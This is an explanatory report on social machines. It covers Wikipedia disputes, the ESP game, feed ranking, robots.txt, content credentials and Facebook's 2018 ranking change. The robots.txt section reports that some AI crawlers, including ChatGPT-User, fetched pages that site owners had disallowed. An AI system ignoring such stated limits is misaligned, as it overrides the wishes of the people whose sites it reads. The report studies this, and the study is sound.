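# Social machines: how AI in social networks affects communication, misinformation and public life

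## What is a social machine?

A social machine is a system of people and software that together perform a task neither could perform alone. In Wikipedia, the usual example, volunteers write the articles and argue over them, while the software stores every version and shows everybody the current one. A ranked social media feed is also a social machine. *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues, 2019) begins with Ushahidi, a website that mapped the violence after Kenya's disputed 2007 election from reports that witnesses sent by email and text message. Each witness saw only a fragment of the violence, but the combined map showed incidents that nobody else had reported.

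The term in this sense comes from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. In his 1999 book *Weaving the Web*, he imagined social machines in which "the people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". *From the Semantic Web to social machines* (Hendler and Berners-Lee, 2009) turned the idea into a research programme for AI.

The 1999 definition doesn't fit all the systems that people call social machines. One exception is reCAPTCHA, which *The Rise of 'Social Machines'* (Haynes, 2015) explains. To keep out spam programs, a website shows each visitor two words. One tests whether the visitor is human. The other comes from an old book, and scanning software has failed to read it. When enough visitors type the same answer to the second word, Google, which bought the system in 2009, can add that word to the digitised book. Here the people do the clerical work.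 *A Storm in an IoT Cup* (Madaan, Nurse and colleagues, 2018) calls the original definition "normative, optimistic and flawed", partly because the roles are so often reversed.

*Social Machines*, by Smart and Shadbolt, therefore drops the fixed roles and keeps the idea that people and machines make complementary contributions to a larger joint process. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, by Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), takes a similar view, describing a task "hardly achievable by any single part". The working definition above follows both, but "could not perform alone" should be read slightly loosely, since it often means "not at that speed or scale". Shadbolt and colleagues accept that a social machine need not include a computer, and count the volunteers who mailed in examples of word usage for the Oxford English Dictionary from 1857 as part of one.

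"Machine" is a metaphor here. Shadbolt and colleagues insist on calling the people participants, not components, because they can leave or use the system in ways its designers never planned. The phrase also has other senses, which this report sets aside. Captain William Allen used it in 1846 for a scheme to promote virtue through public opinion, the novelist Norman Mailer used it in 1968 as an insult, and the philosophers Deleuze and Guattari used it for the sake of paradox. American "machine politics" refers to parties that use handouts to bring out the vote. Some recent authors also stretch the term to cover sociable AI systems, networks of fitness trackers and household devices, or assembly lines and bureaucracies.

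### A disputed Wikipedia article

In 2023, Wikipedia editors disagreed about whether to call Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine, an "oligarch". Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) describes how the argument ended, and Wikipedia's rules describe the steps such an argument can go through.

An editor opens the article, changes a word and saves. The software normally publishes the change at once, keeps the old version and records who made the edit. Anyone who disagrees can restore the old version in a couple of clicks. This makes damage easy to repair, but it also makes it easy for editors to keep overriding each other, which is called an edit war. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, an editor who repeatedly restores a preferred version risks a block, even if that version is correct.

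So editors have to take the disagreement to the talk page, a discussion page attached to the article. Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy requires them to explain a contentious change there and to keep explaining if somebody reverts it. In the Poroshenko case, participants argued enthusiastically on the talk page until one of them, Valentyn, suggested that, since the aim was a neutral page built on published sources, the article could cite the competing views next to each other: what the media wrote, what scholars wrote, what Poroshenko claimed and what Ukrainians told pollsters. The others agreed, and the article has kept that structure since.

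Many disputes go further. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, a consultancy's blog post, describes one from 2026 about whether to call an Indian action film "propaganda". Editors reversed each other's changes, the page was locked to all but experienced editors, and someone opened a Request for Comment, which invites any editor to weigh in. An MIT study, reported in The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, found that as many as a third of these requests went unresolved, often because the people involved were frustrated or worn out. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, administrators may block people for bad behaviour, but they don't rule on content. An elected Arbitration Committee of volunteers handles the worst conflicts. *Conflict and Control*, a study of that committee, counts 1,483 proposed cases on English Wikipedia between 2004 and 2023, or about 74 a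 year.

Outages of ClueBot NG, a program that finds and undoes vandalism on Wikipedia, give some indication of how much this work depends on software. The program went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated the outages as a natural experiment and found that the time taken to undo edits almost doubled. A smaller share of bad edits was undone during the outages. Human editors and other tools undid the rest later, but readers saw the vandalised pages in the meantime.

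The programs also depend on people, but in a different way. No program for storing versions or catching vandals could have settled the dispute over the word "oligarch". A language model could probably draft Valentyn's compromise today, but a draft alone would not end the dispute. It ended because people who disagreed were willing to accept the text.

The process may still produce unfair text. Sanger (2026) argues in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* that the editors who close discussions and declare a consensus often take sides, and that they routinely present contested claims as fact. Sanger co-founded Wikipedia and has become one of its sharper critics. His evidence is an invitation to open almost any long-standing article on a culture-war topic and read its talk page, which makes it hard to estimate how often the problem occurs. But the Poroshenko story doesn't answer his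 complaint, because it is a single success told by admirers.

### Taking part without meaning to

Wikipedia's editors know that they are making an encyclopedia, whereas players of the ESP game labeled images while trying to score points. Von Ahn and Dabbish put this guessing game online in 2003, when computers were still poor at telling what a picture showed, and described it in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*.

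The server paired strangers at random, showed both the same image and gave them no way to communicate. Each player tried to guess what the other was typing. When both had entered the same word, they scored and moved on to the next image. They had 2.5 minutes to get through up to 15 images. The image was all they had in common, so the easiest way to match was to type something that was in it, even though nobody had asked them to describe it. A matched word became a label for the image and a "taboo word" that later pairs could not use for it, which pushed them from "man" or "picture" towards something more specific. If too few people were online, the server could pair a player with a recording of somebody's earlier game.

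In four months 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. The labels that von Ahn and Dabbish checked were good. Fifteen people who had not played looked at 20 images with six labels each, and judged on average 5.1 of the six useful for describing the picture to someone who couldn't see it. The 20 came from images that had already collected more than five labels, so the test doesn't cover images with fewer. The paper's most quoted estimate, that 5,000 people could label every image on Google in 31 days, extrapolates from the average rate of play and assumes that they play without stopping. Google licensed the game in 2006 to make its own version, which it closed in September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

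YouTube needs even less from its participants, who have no talk page and never agree to contribute. They choose a video, watch some of it and leave. Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out that this produces high-quality information about the videos as a by-product. The recommendation system learns from it what to suggest to the next person.

Researchers disagree about whether such systems are social machines. Smart and Shadbolt think a social machine requires active participation, so a site where people only browse doesn't qualify. Shadbolt and colleagues accept reCAPTCHA as a social machine but see little to gain from studying it as one, because the people in it never communicate. They are more interested in Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where paid workers do small tasks separately but know they belong to a workforce and have built their own forums. They are most interested in Wikipedia, which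 cannot work unless its participants deal with each other. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also count systems whose participants are unwitting.

For social media the wider usage seems more useful. A person who pauses over a post for ten seconds has changed what other people will see, even if they didn't mean to. A participant is therefore anyone whose actions form part of a social machine, whether or not they know it. Including people who don't know they are taking part raises an ethical problem that mostly doesn't arise with Wikipedia. Haynes calls reCAPTCHA "purely exploitative", arguing that its goal has nothing to do with the needs of the people it uses. It also matters more who controls such a system when its participants can't see it.

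### Where AI sits in a human network

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) lists recommending, helping people write, conversing and moderating among the things AI systems now do in everyday social life. A single post on a social network can involve all four. Suppose somebody posts that a town's tap water is unsafe.

AI may have written all or part of the post. The author might have asked a chatbot to tidy up a draft, or to write the whole thing from a one-line instruction. If software runs the account, the post may have no human author in the ordinary sense.

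AI then ranks it. Feed ranking is the automatic choice and ordering of the posts each user sees. A typical system estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep looking at each candidate post. These measurable reactions are called engagement. The system combines the estimates into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, so one person may see the water post first while a neighbour doesn't see it at all.

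A reader who doubts a claim in a post can ask a chatbot whether it is true. On some networks, the reader can now do this by tagging the chatbot in a reply, and its answer appears in the same thread, where other people read it.

Finally, AI moderates the post. A program scores it for signs that it breaks the network's rules, removes it if the score is high enough, and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Wikipedia's bots have long handled spam and vandalism in roughly this way.

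Moderation is close to the administration that Berners-Lee had in mind for the machine. Ranking also looks like administration, but it determines which creative work people see. Writing and answering are creative work, which he reserved for people.

### Basic terms

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. During training, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. It writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers also train it further, partly on human judgements of its answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with a conversational interface, and many can also search the Web. The basic prediction procedure does not guarantee that fluent sentences are true.

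An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. The model proposes an action, such as a search or a post. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes the next action. Stored notes let the agent resume work days later. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network on which agents write the posts. Moltbook is a borderline case because Shadbolt and colleagues would probably not count a network without humans as a social machine unless someone could explain how it came to have none.

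An automated account, or bot, is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. It needn't use a language model (a ten-line script can post the weather every morning), and it needn't deceive anyone, as ClueBot NG shows. Disclosing that an account is a bot can change how people treat it. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others, in which people repeatedly played a game that rewards betraying a partner, although both players do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Each person played with a human or a bot, and the experimenters either told them truthfully which it was or lied. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when people learned they were playing with a bot. An operator who wants influence therefore has a reason not to disclose that an account is automated.

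Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of those who spread it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, people on 4chan and elsewhere tried to work out who the bombers were, with results that Shadbolt and colleagues describe as close to farce. A wrong name posted in good faith was misinformation, but it would have been disinformation if the person posting it had known it was wrong and wanted the crowd to pursue it. People who then believed it and passed it on would have spread disinformation without meaning to deceive anyone. Researchers can rarely tell the two apart from the wording of a post. They can count false claims from the posts alone, but to show disinformation they need evidence about who was behind the accounts and what those people knew.

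## What did Hendler and Berners-Lee propose, and what came of it?

In the 2009 paper that turned social machines into a research programme, Hendler and Berners-Lee described Wikipedia, blogs, Facebook and MySpace as "very early social machines". They complained mainly that these sites worked in isolation, although the communities that used them overlapped. The sites' programmers had also written most of the rules into the software. A patients' group that wanted its own rules about who could see its members' data, for example, had to persuade a company to change its site or build a new one.

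Hendler and Berners-Lee thought that no single set of social rules would suit every community, and they doubted that anyone could design the next generation of social machines in one deliberate effort. They wanted tools with which scientists, schoolchildren or activists could build a social machine, share it with other groups and adapt it. Designs that worked would then spread and improve through use. The problems they had in mind ranged from cancer and climate change to a social issue facing a community on the south side of Chicago.

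### The Semantic Web

The foundation for these tools was the Semantic Web, which Hendler and Berners-Lee had both helped to develop. An ordinary web page is written for people. Someone who reads "Dr Osei works at Northside Clinic" learns where a doctor works, but to most software in 2009 the sentence was just a string of letters. On the Semantic Web, the publisher also states the fact in a form that programs can process. The doctor, the clinic and the relation "works at" each have an identifier, which looks like a web address and means the same thing wherever it appears. If another site uses the same identifier for the clinic and lists its opening hours, a program can combine the two facts to work out when Dr Osei might be in, which neither site published.

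Hendler and Berners-Lee saw the Semantic Web as the next step after the Internet and the Web. The Internet let programmers connect computers without thinking about cables, and the Web let people link documents without thinking about computers. The Semantic Web would let them refer to people, chemicals or agreements without thinking about which documents mentioned them.

Somebody has to supply all these descriptions. Hendler and Berners-Lee advised breaking the work into steps so small that ordinary people would have some reason to do them, much as the ESP game had done with image labels. Language models have since removed part of this problem, because they can extract facts from prose that nobody has marked up. But the extracted facts don't come with a record of their source unless developers add one.

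### Rules, context and disagreement

Hendler and Berners-Lee thought the Semantic Web of 2009 lacked data about social expectations. A publisher could state that a photo showed a certain person, but it was much harder to state that the person had shared it only with family, or how far to trust the publisher. They wanted communities to write such expectations, along with privacy and copyright law, as rules that programs could apply across many sites.

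Hendler and Berners-Lee acknowledged a problem with using classical logic on the Web, where error, disagreement or malice is certain to produce contradictions. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose one site's rules make a photo public and another's make it private. If the photo is public, the statement "the photo is public or anyone may read any medical record" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But the photo is also private, so the first half is false and the second must be true. A program that reasons this way would conclude that anyone may read any medical record. Logicians have designed systems that prevent a contradiction from implying everything, but in 2009 none worked at the scale of the Web. Rule languages rich enough for real policies also tended to make some questions too slow to answer in practice and others impossible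 to answer.

Rules also have to depend on context. The paper's example is an ambulance crew that needs an accident victim's medical record. The normal procedure may take too long, and treating the victim without the record can be fatal. Hendler and Berners-Lee proposed a system that lets the crew override the access restriction. It first warns them that opening the record is illegal unless somebody's life is in danger. It also logs the access, so someone who lies about an emergency will get the record but leave evidence.

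Hendler and Berners-Lee also wanted software that could hold conflicting views of the same data, so that each community could attach its own interpretation and examine others' interpretations, including the assumptions behind them. Scientists who disagree about climate change, for example, may start from the same meteorological findings. The Wikipedia editors who settled the dispute over the word "oligarch" did something like this by hand. The climate example shows a weakness in the idea. Hendler and Berners-Lee acknowledged that most scientists were on one side, but a reader who sees two interpretations next to each other can't tell from the layout which one the evidence supports.

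### Accountability in place of access control

The last two demands were for provenance and accountability. Provenance is the record of where information came from and how it was changed. A claim on the Web may combine data from several sources, and programs may have combined some of it. Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted software to track which conclusions depended on which sources, so people could inspect the reasoning and decide whether to trust it.

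Hendler and Berners-Lee proposed accountability as an alternative to relying on access control, which sets in advance who may see a piece of data but does little about what those people do with their copy. They thought people would share more if they could state how others may use their data and find out who had broken the rules.

Their working example was robots.txt, a text file that site owners put in a standard place to ask crawlers to stay out of parts of a site. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, for search engines and other purposes. An owner might write the line "User-agent: ExampleBot" followed by "Disallow: /private/" to ask the crawler named ExampleBot to stay out of one folder. The Dutch developer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, according to *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, a history by the web-scraping company Zyte.

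The file cannot stop the crawler, but the site's server can log every request, so the administrator can check the private folder's records for ExampleBot. If it is there, the administrator can block its network address from the entire site, including the pages it was allowed to visit.

Hendler and Berners-Lee admitted that this gives power only to administrators, since most people who publish on a large site can't read its logs or edit its robots.txt file. They wanted to extend the same powers to everyone, and to cover how people use information as well as who fetches it. Researchers had built only small prototypes of programs that could read a data-use policy and check whether a particular use complied.

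### The 2016 book and SOCIAM

In the 2009 paper, AI mostly works in the background, applying rules and tracing sources. Hendler and Mulvehill gave it a more visible role in *Social Machines* (2016), a book for general readers. They argued that computers were moving from passive providers of information to "active participants in our social sphere", and were thinking of Siri, Alexa and self-driving cars. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute warned in its announcement of the book that the "person" at the other end of a connection might now be a computer. Hendler added that people give machines new data about themselves by interacting with them, and that companies, governments and "adversarial organizations" might use it.

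In Britain, the SOCIAM project began studying social machines in 2012, with public funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council until 2018. It brought together researchers at Southampton, Oxford and Edinburgh, and Berners-Lee was one of its investigators. They aimed to map the kinds of social machine that existed, understand how these machines developed and list the skills needed to design them. In their book on the project, Shadbolt and colleagues are more cautious about engineering than the 2009 paper was. They write that social machines "cannot be built" because designers can supply the technology but not the participants.

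One of their examples shows how much can depend on participants' incentives. In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten weather balloons around the United States and offered a prize for finding them all. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, promised a share of the money to anyone who found a balloon and to anyone who had recruited a person who earned a share. Without the payment for recruiting, telling a friend about the contest would only have created a rival. The team grew from 4 people to more than 5,000 through social media and found all the balloons in under ten hours.

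Hendler and Mulvehill counted AI systems that enter human social life as social machines. Shadbolt and colleagues explicitly declined to, arguing that such systems "aren't socially constituted" even if they can handle social situations. In 2019 this was mostly a question of definition, but it has become more practical now that language models write posts and reply to people in public. A chatbot that talks privately with one person would probably still fail SOCIAM's test. But a chatbot that answers in a public thread is part of a system in which people also deal with each other, and it would be hard to explain what happens there without mentioning the chatbot.

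### What communities can build now

Communities can now do some of what the 2009 paper proposed. After the Kenyan crisis, Ushahidi's developers repackaged their mapping software, and volunteers used it to map Port-au-Prince after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Shadbolt and colleagues report that crowdsourced maps have become a standard response to a crisis. They also describe the Cajun Navy, a group of boat owners in Louisiana who rescued flood victims in 2016. The boat owners found people through a Facebook group and coordinated the rescues with a location-sharing app and a walkie-talkie app.

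This meets the demand only partly. The boat owners could put together a social machine within days, but they built it from companies' products and could not change the rules of any of them. The two systems that now come closest to the paper's demands for accountability and provenance are robots.txt and a newer standard called content credentials. Neither uses the more ambitious plan, in which communities publish linked rules and programs reason about them. Both use fairly simple, fixed formats, which avoids the problem with contradictions but limits what people can express.

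### AI crawlers and robots.txt

AI companies run crawlers to collect training text, build search indexes and fetch pages while a chatbot is answering a question. Many site owners have used robots.txt to refuse these crawlers. For its *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026), AnswerIndex checked 10,000 of the most popular websites and could retrieve a robots.txt file from 6,368. Of these, 16.8% disallowed GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but only 6.7% disallowed OpenAI's search crawler.

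News sites refuse AI crawlers much more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets, to compare reputable news sites with sites that often publish false claims. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. If AI companies obey these files, their training data may be less reliable, although they can buy licences or filter out bad sites.

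Whether crawlers comply with robots.txt depends on the company that runs them. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested this on a busy website at Duke University in early 2025. They put up four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each. One version allowed most crawlers into only a single folder, and the strictest banned most of them from every page. Under the full ban, the researchers measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt, since an obedient crawler would fetch nothing else. Under the partial ban, they also counted requests to the permitted folder as compliant.

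| Crawler | Company | Compliance with partial ban | Compliance with full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0% | 3% |

These figures come from one site and, for some crawlers, from few visits. A low score may also be unfair to the company, because anyone can run a crawler under somebody else's name, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some did. Other crawlers may not have known about the new rules, since fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers in the study consistently rechecked robots.txt within a week.

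OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, had a perfect score under the full ban in 2025. But Darth Sahara (2026) more recently reported in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, that it had bypassed robots.txt on 54% of the pages checked on European sites. OpenAI doesn't treat this as a malfunction. Its documentation warns site owners that the file may not stop this crawler, as Southern (2026) describes in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. There is a case for that position, since asking a chatbot to read a page is close to opening it in a browser. But the crawler is still fetching pages that site owners have asked it not to fetch.

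The next step in the 2009 example was to find the offender in the log and ban it. This works badly against operators who hide. The blocking that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues observed relied only on the crawler's declared name, so a false name would defeat it. Banning a network address is stronger, but operators can switch to another one. "Headless browsers", which are ordinary web browsers that a program controls, often don't identify themselves as crawlers, and their compliance with the full ban at Duke was about 1%. Some people now recommend tarpits, which trap crawlers that ignore the rules in an endless supply of fake pages.

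Site owners can state their wishes more precisely than before. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an extra line for robots.txt, introduced by the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, that lets them set separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. This is a small version of the machine-readable rules that Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted, and it includes some context, because permission can depend on the purpose. However, an owner who permits search but refuses training can't check compliance from the server's log, which shows only that a company fetched a page, not whether it later trained a model on it. Accountability on the Web is therefore only partly in place. It works for crawlers that identify themselves and belong to companies that want to be seen complying, and it covers the fetching of data much better than its use.

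### Content credentials

Provenance has had more support from industry. In 2021 six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing content credentials, a standard for recording how someone made an image, video or sound file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard.

When a camera or an AI image generator that supports the standard creates a file, it attaches a manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this is a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The software calculates a short code from the file's contents, puts the code in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or a device. Editing software can add its own signed statements. Anyone with a checking tool can then repeat the calculation, and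 the result won't match if somebody has altered the protected parts of the picture or the manifest.

A valid signature shows who vouches for the file. It doesn't show that the picture is true, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft. For example, a photo of a staged event can have valid credentials.

The credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old manifest, and most websites discard the manifest when they process an upload. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it had content credentials and posted it on eight social platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube told users that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. Several of the platforms'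 owners sat on C2PA's steering committee.

A platform could in principle read the credentials, label the post as AI-generated and then discard the credentials. When Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested labelling in October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of its 516 AI-generated posts. In a smaller audit in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only one that hadn't improved. Some failures occurred because companies record that an image is AI-generated in different ways. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, pointed out that Pinterest recognised the credentials on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's. Meta's image generator used an older kind of tag, which Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

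Better cooperation between platforms would fix much of this, but it wouldn't stop people who want to deceive. They can remove the credentials before posting, and Indicator found that saving a video to a laptop or cropping it could be enough to strip them out. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that to discourage removal, a platform would have to treat every file without credentials as suspicious. That would make sense only if nearly all genuine files had them, and at present most don't.

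The standard itself also has weaknesses. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that an attacker can replace the time stamp on a signed file without detection. They also describe how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. A genuine image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

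Young and colleagues propose a way to recover lost credentials. The generator would also hide a watermark containing a reference number in the picture. If a platform strips the manifest, a checking tool could use the number to retrieve a stored copy of it. This seems the most promising option for images and video from companies that cooperate, though Microsoft helped to found C2PA and so has an interest in its success. It would do much less for written posts. The standard can attach signed metadata to a PDF or an Office document, but not to a few sentences typed into a social network, and paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text. A post claiming that a town's tap water is unsafe would normally have no credentials, whether a resident or a language model wrote it.

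## Who controls a social machine?

Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted communities to write the rules of their own social machines. On social media a company usually writes them, though it may not control everything that happens there. Control can mean deciding what a system is for, or being able to change what it does. Some researchers think the participants have control, others think the machine or its owners do, and others think no single part does. The disagreement matters because whoever has control is the obvious one to blame for harm and to ask for a remedy.

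### The participants

Shadbolt and colleagues distinguish a social machine from the platform that hosts it. A platform such as Facebook exists to let people communicate about anything. A social machine has a more specific purpose, which comes from the people in it. One platform can therefore host thousands of social machines, and one social machine can spread over several platforms. The Cajun Navy's purpose was to rescue flood victims, although none of the products it used were designed for that.

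Participants sometimes gain a little power that the owner never offered. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for example, adopted Turkopticon, a tool that lets them publicly review the people who hire them.

But people can have their own purposes on a platform without having power over it. Between 2009 and 2012, Shadbolt and colleagues report, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its privacy policies. If a proposed change attracted 7,000 comments, Facebook put it to a vote, but the result was binding only if 30% of all users took part. That would have required hundreds of millions of voters, and turnout never reached 0.5%. Each vote produced a majority of at least 74%, but Facebook ignored all but one of the results. In the last vote, 88% of 668,000 voters wanted to keep the voting system, but Facebook scrapped it.

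Facebook gave users very little time to campaign and no way to amend a proposal, and it made them download an app to vote, so the low turnout doesn't necessarily mean they didn't care. Discover Society's *The social in the platform trap* (2017), a criticism from within the field, argues more broadly that platform providers' economic goals distort how participants' actions turn into collective outcomes.

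If the purpose belongs to the participants, they should carry most of the responsibility. This reasoning seems right for a group with a shared aim, such as the people on 4chan who set out to identify the Boston bombers. It works less well for a ranked feed, where most people share no aim and just want something to read.

### The machine

Cristianini and Scantamburlo start from two ways of designing a social machine. In a top-down design, somebody divides a task into steps and tells people to carry them out, as on an assembly line. In a bottom-up design, people pursue their own aims under rules that make their actions produce some other result. Players of the ESP game wanted points but produced image labels. Bidders on eBay want to buy cheaply, and together they set a price. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies how to choose such rules by working backwards from the desired outcome.

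Some bottom-up systems can adapt to changes in their surroundings without new instructions, which an assembly line can't do. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call them autonomous social machines. Such a system acts to increase some measurable quantity, and no participant can determine its overall behavior. YouTube's recommendation system is an example, since it can handle videos and users that didn't exist when engineers built it. These systems typically aim to increase clicks, sales or profit, which are not their users' goals. They have goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, without wanting anything.

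The thermostat also shows how the control works. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target, switches the heating on or off and measures again. Uber applies a similar loop to people. Passengers rate their driver out of five stars, and the software compares the driver's average with a minimum, which was 4.6 on some of Uber's services. Drivers who fall below it may lose access to the app. Other drivers know this and adjust their behaviour, which affects the next set of ratings.

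A ranked feed differs mainly in having no fixed target, since more engagement always counts as better. The system measures what people react to, shows them more of it and measures again. People who write posts also notice what gets reactions and write more of it, so each round of measurement includes behaviour that earlier rounds encouraged. In *Researching Social Machines*, O'Hara describes users of some of these systems as both the data and its first processors, whose choices feed predictions that may then narrow their options. O'Hara is also one of Shadbolt's co-authors, so the two views are closer than they first seem.

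In 2013 the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments state the outcome they want, measure results in real time and keep adjusting the rules. He called this algorithmic regulation, and gave Uber as an example of how well it could work. Cristianini and Scantamburlo are much more worried about it. One of their cases is the Chinese county of Suining, which gave every citizen 1,000 points and deducted 50 for a drunk-driving conviction or 35 for having a child without permission. The county used the totals to sort people into classes from A to D, which affected their access to jobs and loans. It dropped the classes after criticism in the state media.

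One problem with such loops is that they act on what they can measure. A passenger's rating is only a proxy for good service, and some Uber drivers tolerate abusive passengers because they fear a bad review. University rankings were meant to inform the public, but universities began hiring "ranking managers" and changing their internal rules to score better. Cristianini and Scantamburlo therefore recommend judging a system by its effects, and quote the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". This is a good answer to owners who point to their intentions, but taken literally it would count unwanted side effects, such as traffic jams on roads, as purposes.

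They also doubt that people can simply leave. As a system grows, people lose more by staying out, until joining is voluntary only in theory. An academic who refuses to be scored may lose opportunities to colleagues who accept it.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo write that whoever sets the rules for calculating the scores in an autonomous machine has the power to steer the group. They don't conclude that the machine's autonomy excuses its owner, even if nobody told the software to produce a harmful result. They want participants and owners to share responsibility, after public debate about which decisions the system may make. They also ask who would be in charge of changing the goal if it began to do damage, a question that had a fairly clear answer at Facebook.

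### The owners

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing "the goal I give our product teams" from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri, who was then in charge of Facebook's main feed, the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would give priority to posts that start conversations. By this time Facebook's users no longer had even a nominal vote.

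Zuckerberg said the change would improve people's well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for them than interacting with friends. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new scoring formula gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes.

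The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users held up better. In surveys that summer, however, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and political parties had adapted to Facebook's new ranking. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts now spread best, and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but used what worked. The company's data scientists concluded that the weight given to reshares was amplifying angry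 voices.

Some of this evidence comes from people with a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own nastiness. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades. But the data scientists had no obvious reason to find fault with their employer's product, and they could see data that outsiders couldn't.

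Facebook's handling of their proposed fixes is better evidence about control. One part of the formula boosted posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook weakened it for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the fix to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it caused too large a drop in the interaction that the 2018 change was meant to produce. Facebook did not announce that it was expanding tests of a similar change for political posts until August 2021.

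Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that when Facebook stopped counting the angry emoji in its ranking, users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

The owner's control was still far from complete. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but according to Nieman Lab, a few posts scored so high that they stayed at the top of the feed even with half their score. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

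If owners have the most control, their blame should depend on what they knew. Facebook may not have foreseen in 2018 that political parties would become more negative, although an employee had asked whether giving emoji reactions more weight than likes would favour controversial posts. By April 2020, Facebook had reports from its own researchers and a fix that had worked in tests. Keeping the formula after that meant accepting known side effects.

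### The interaction

Another answer is that the outcome depends on how the parts interact, so nobody can find its cause by looking at one part alone. In *Understanding Human-Machine Networks*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2015) study networks in which machines change what passes between people, rather than only transmitting it as an ordinary telephone network does. In a later review, *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue that the collective outcomes of such systems "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone" and call for a new sociology of humans and machines.

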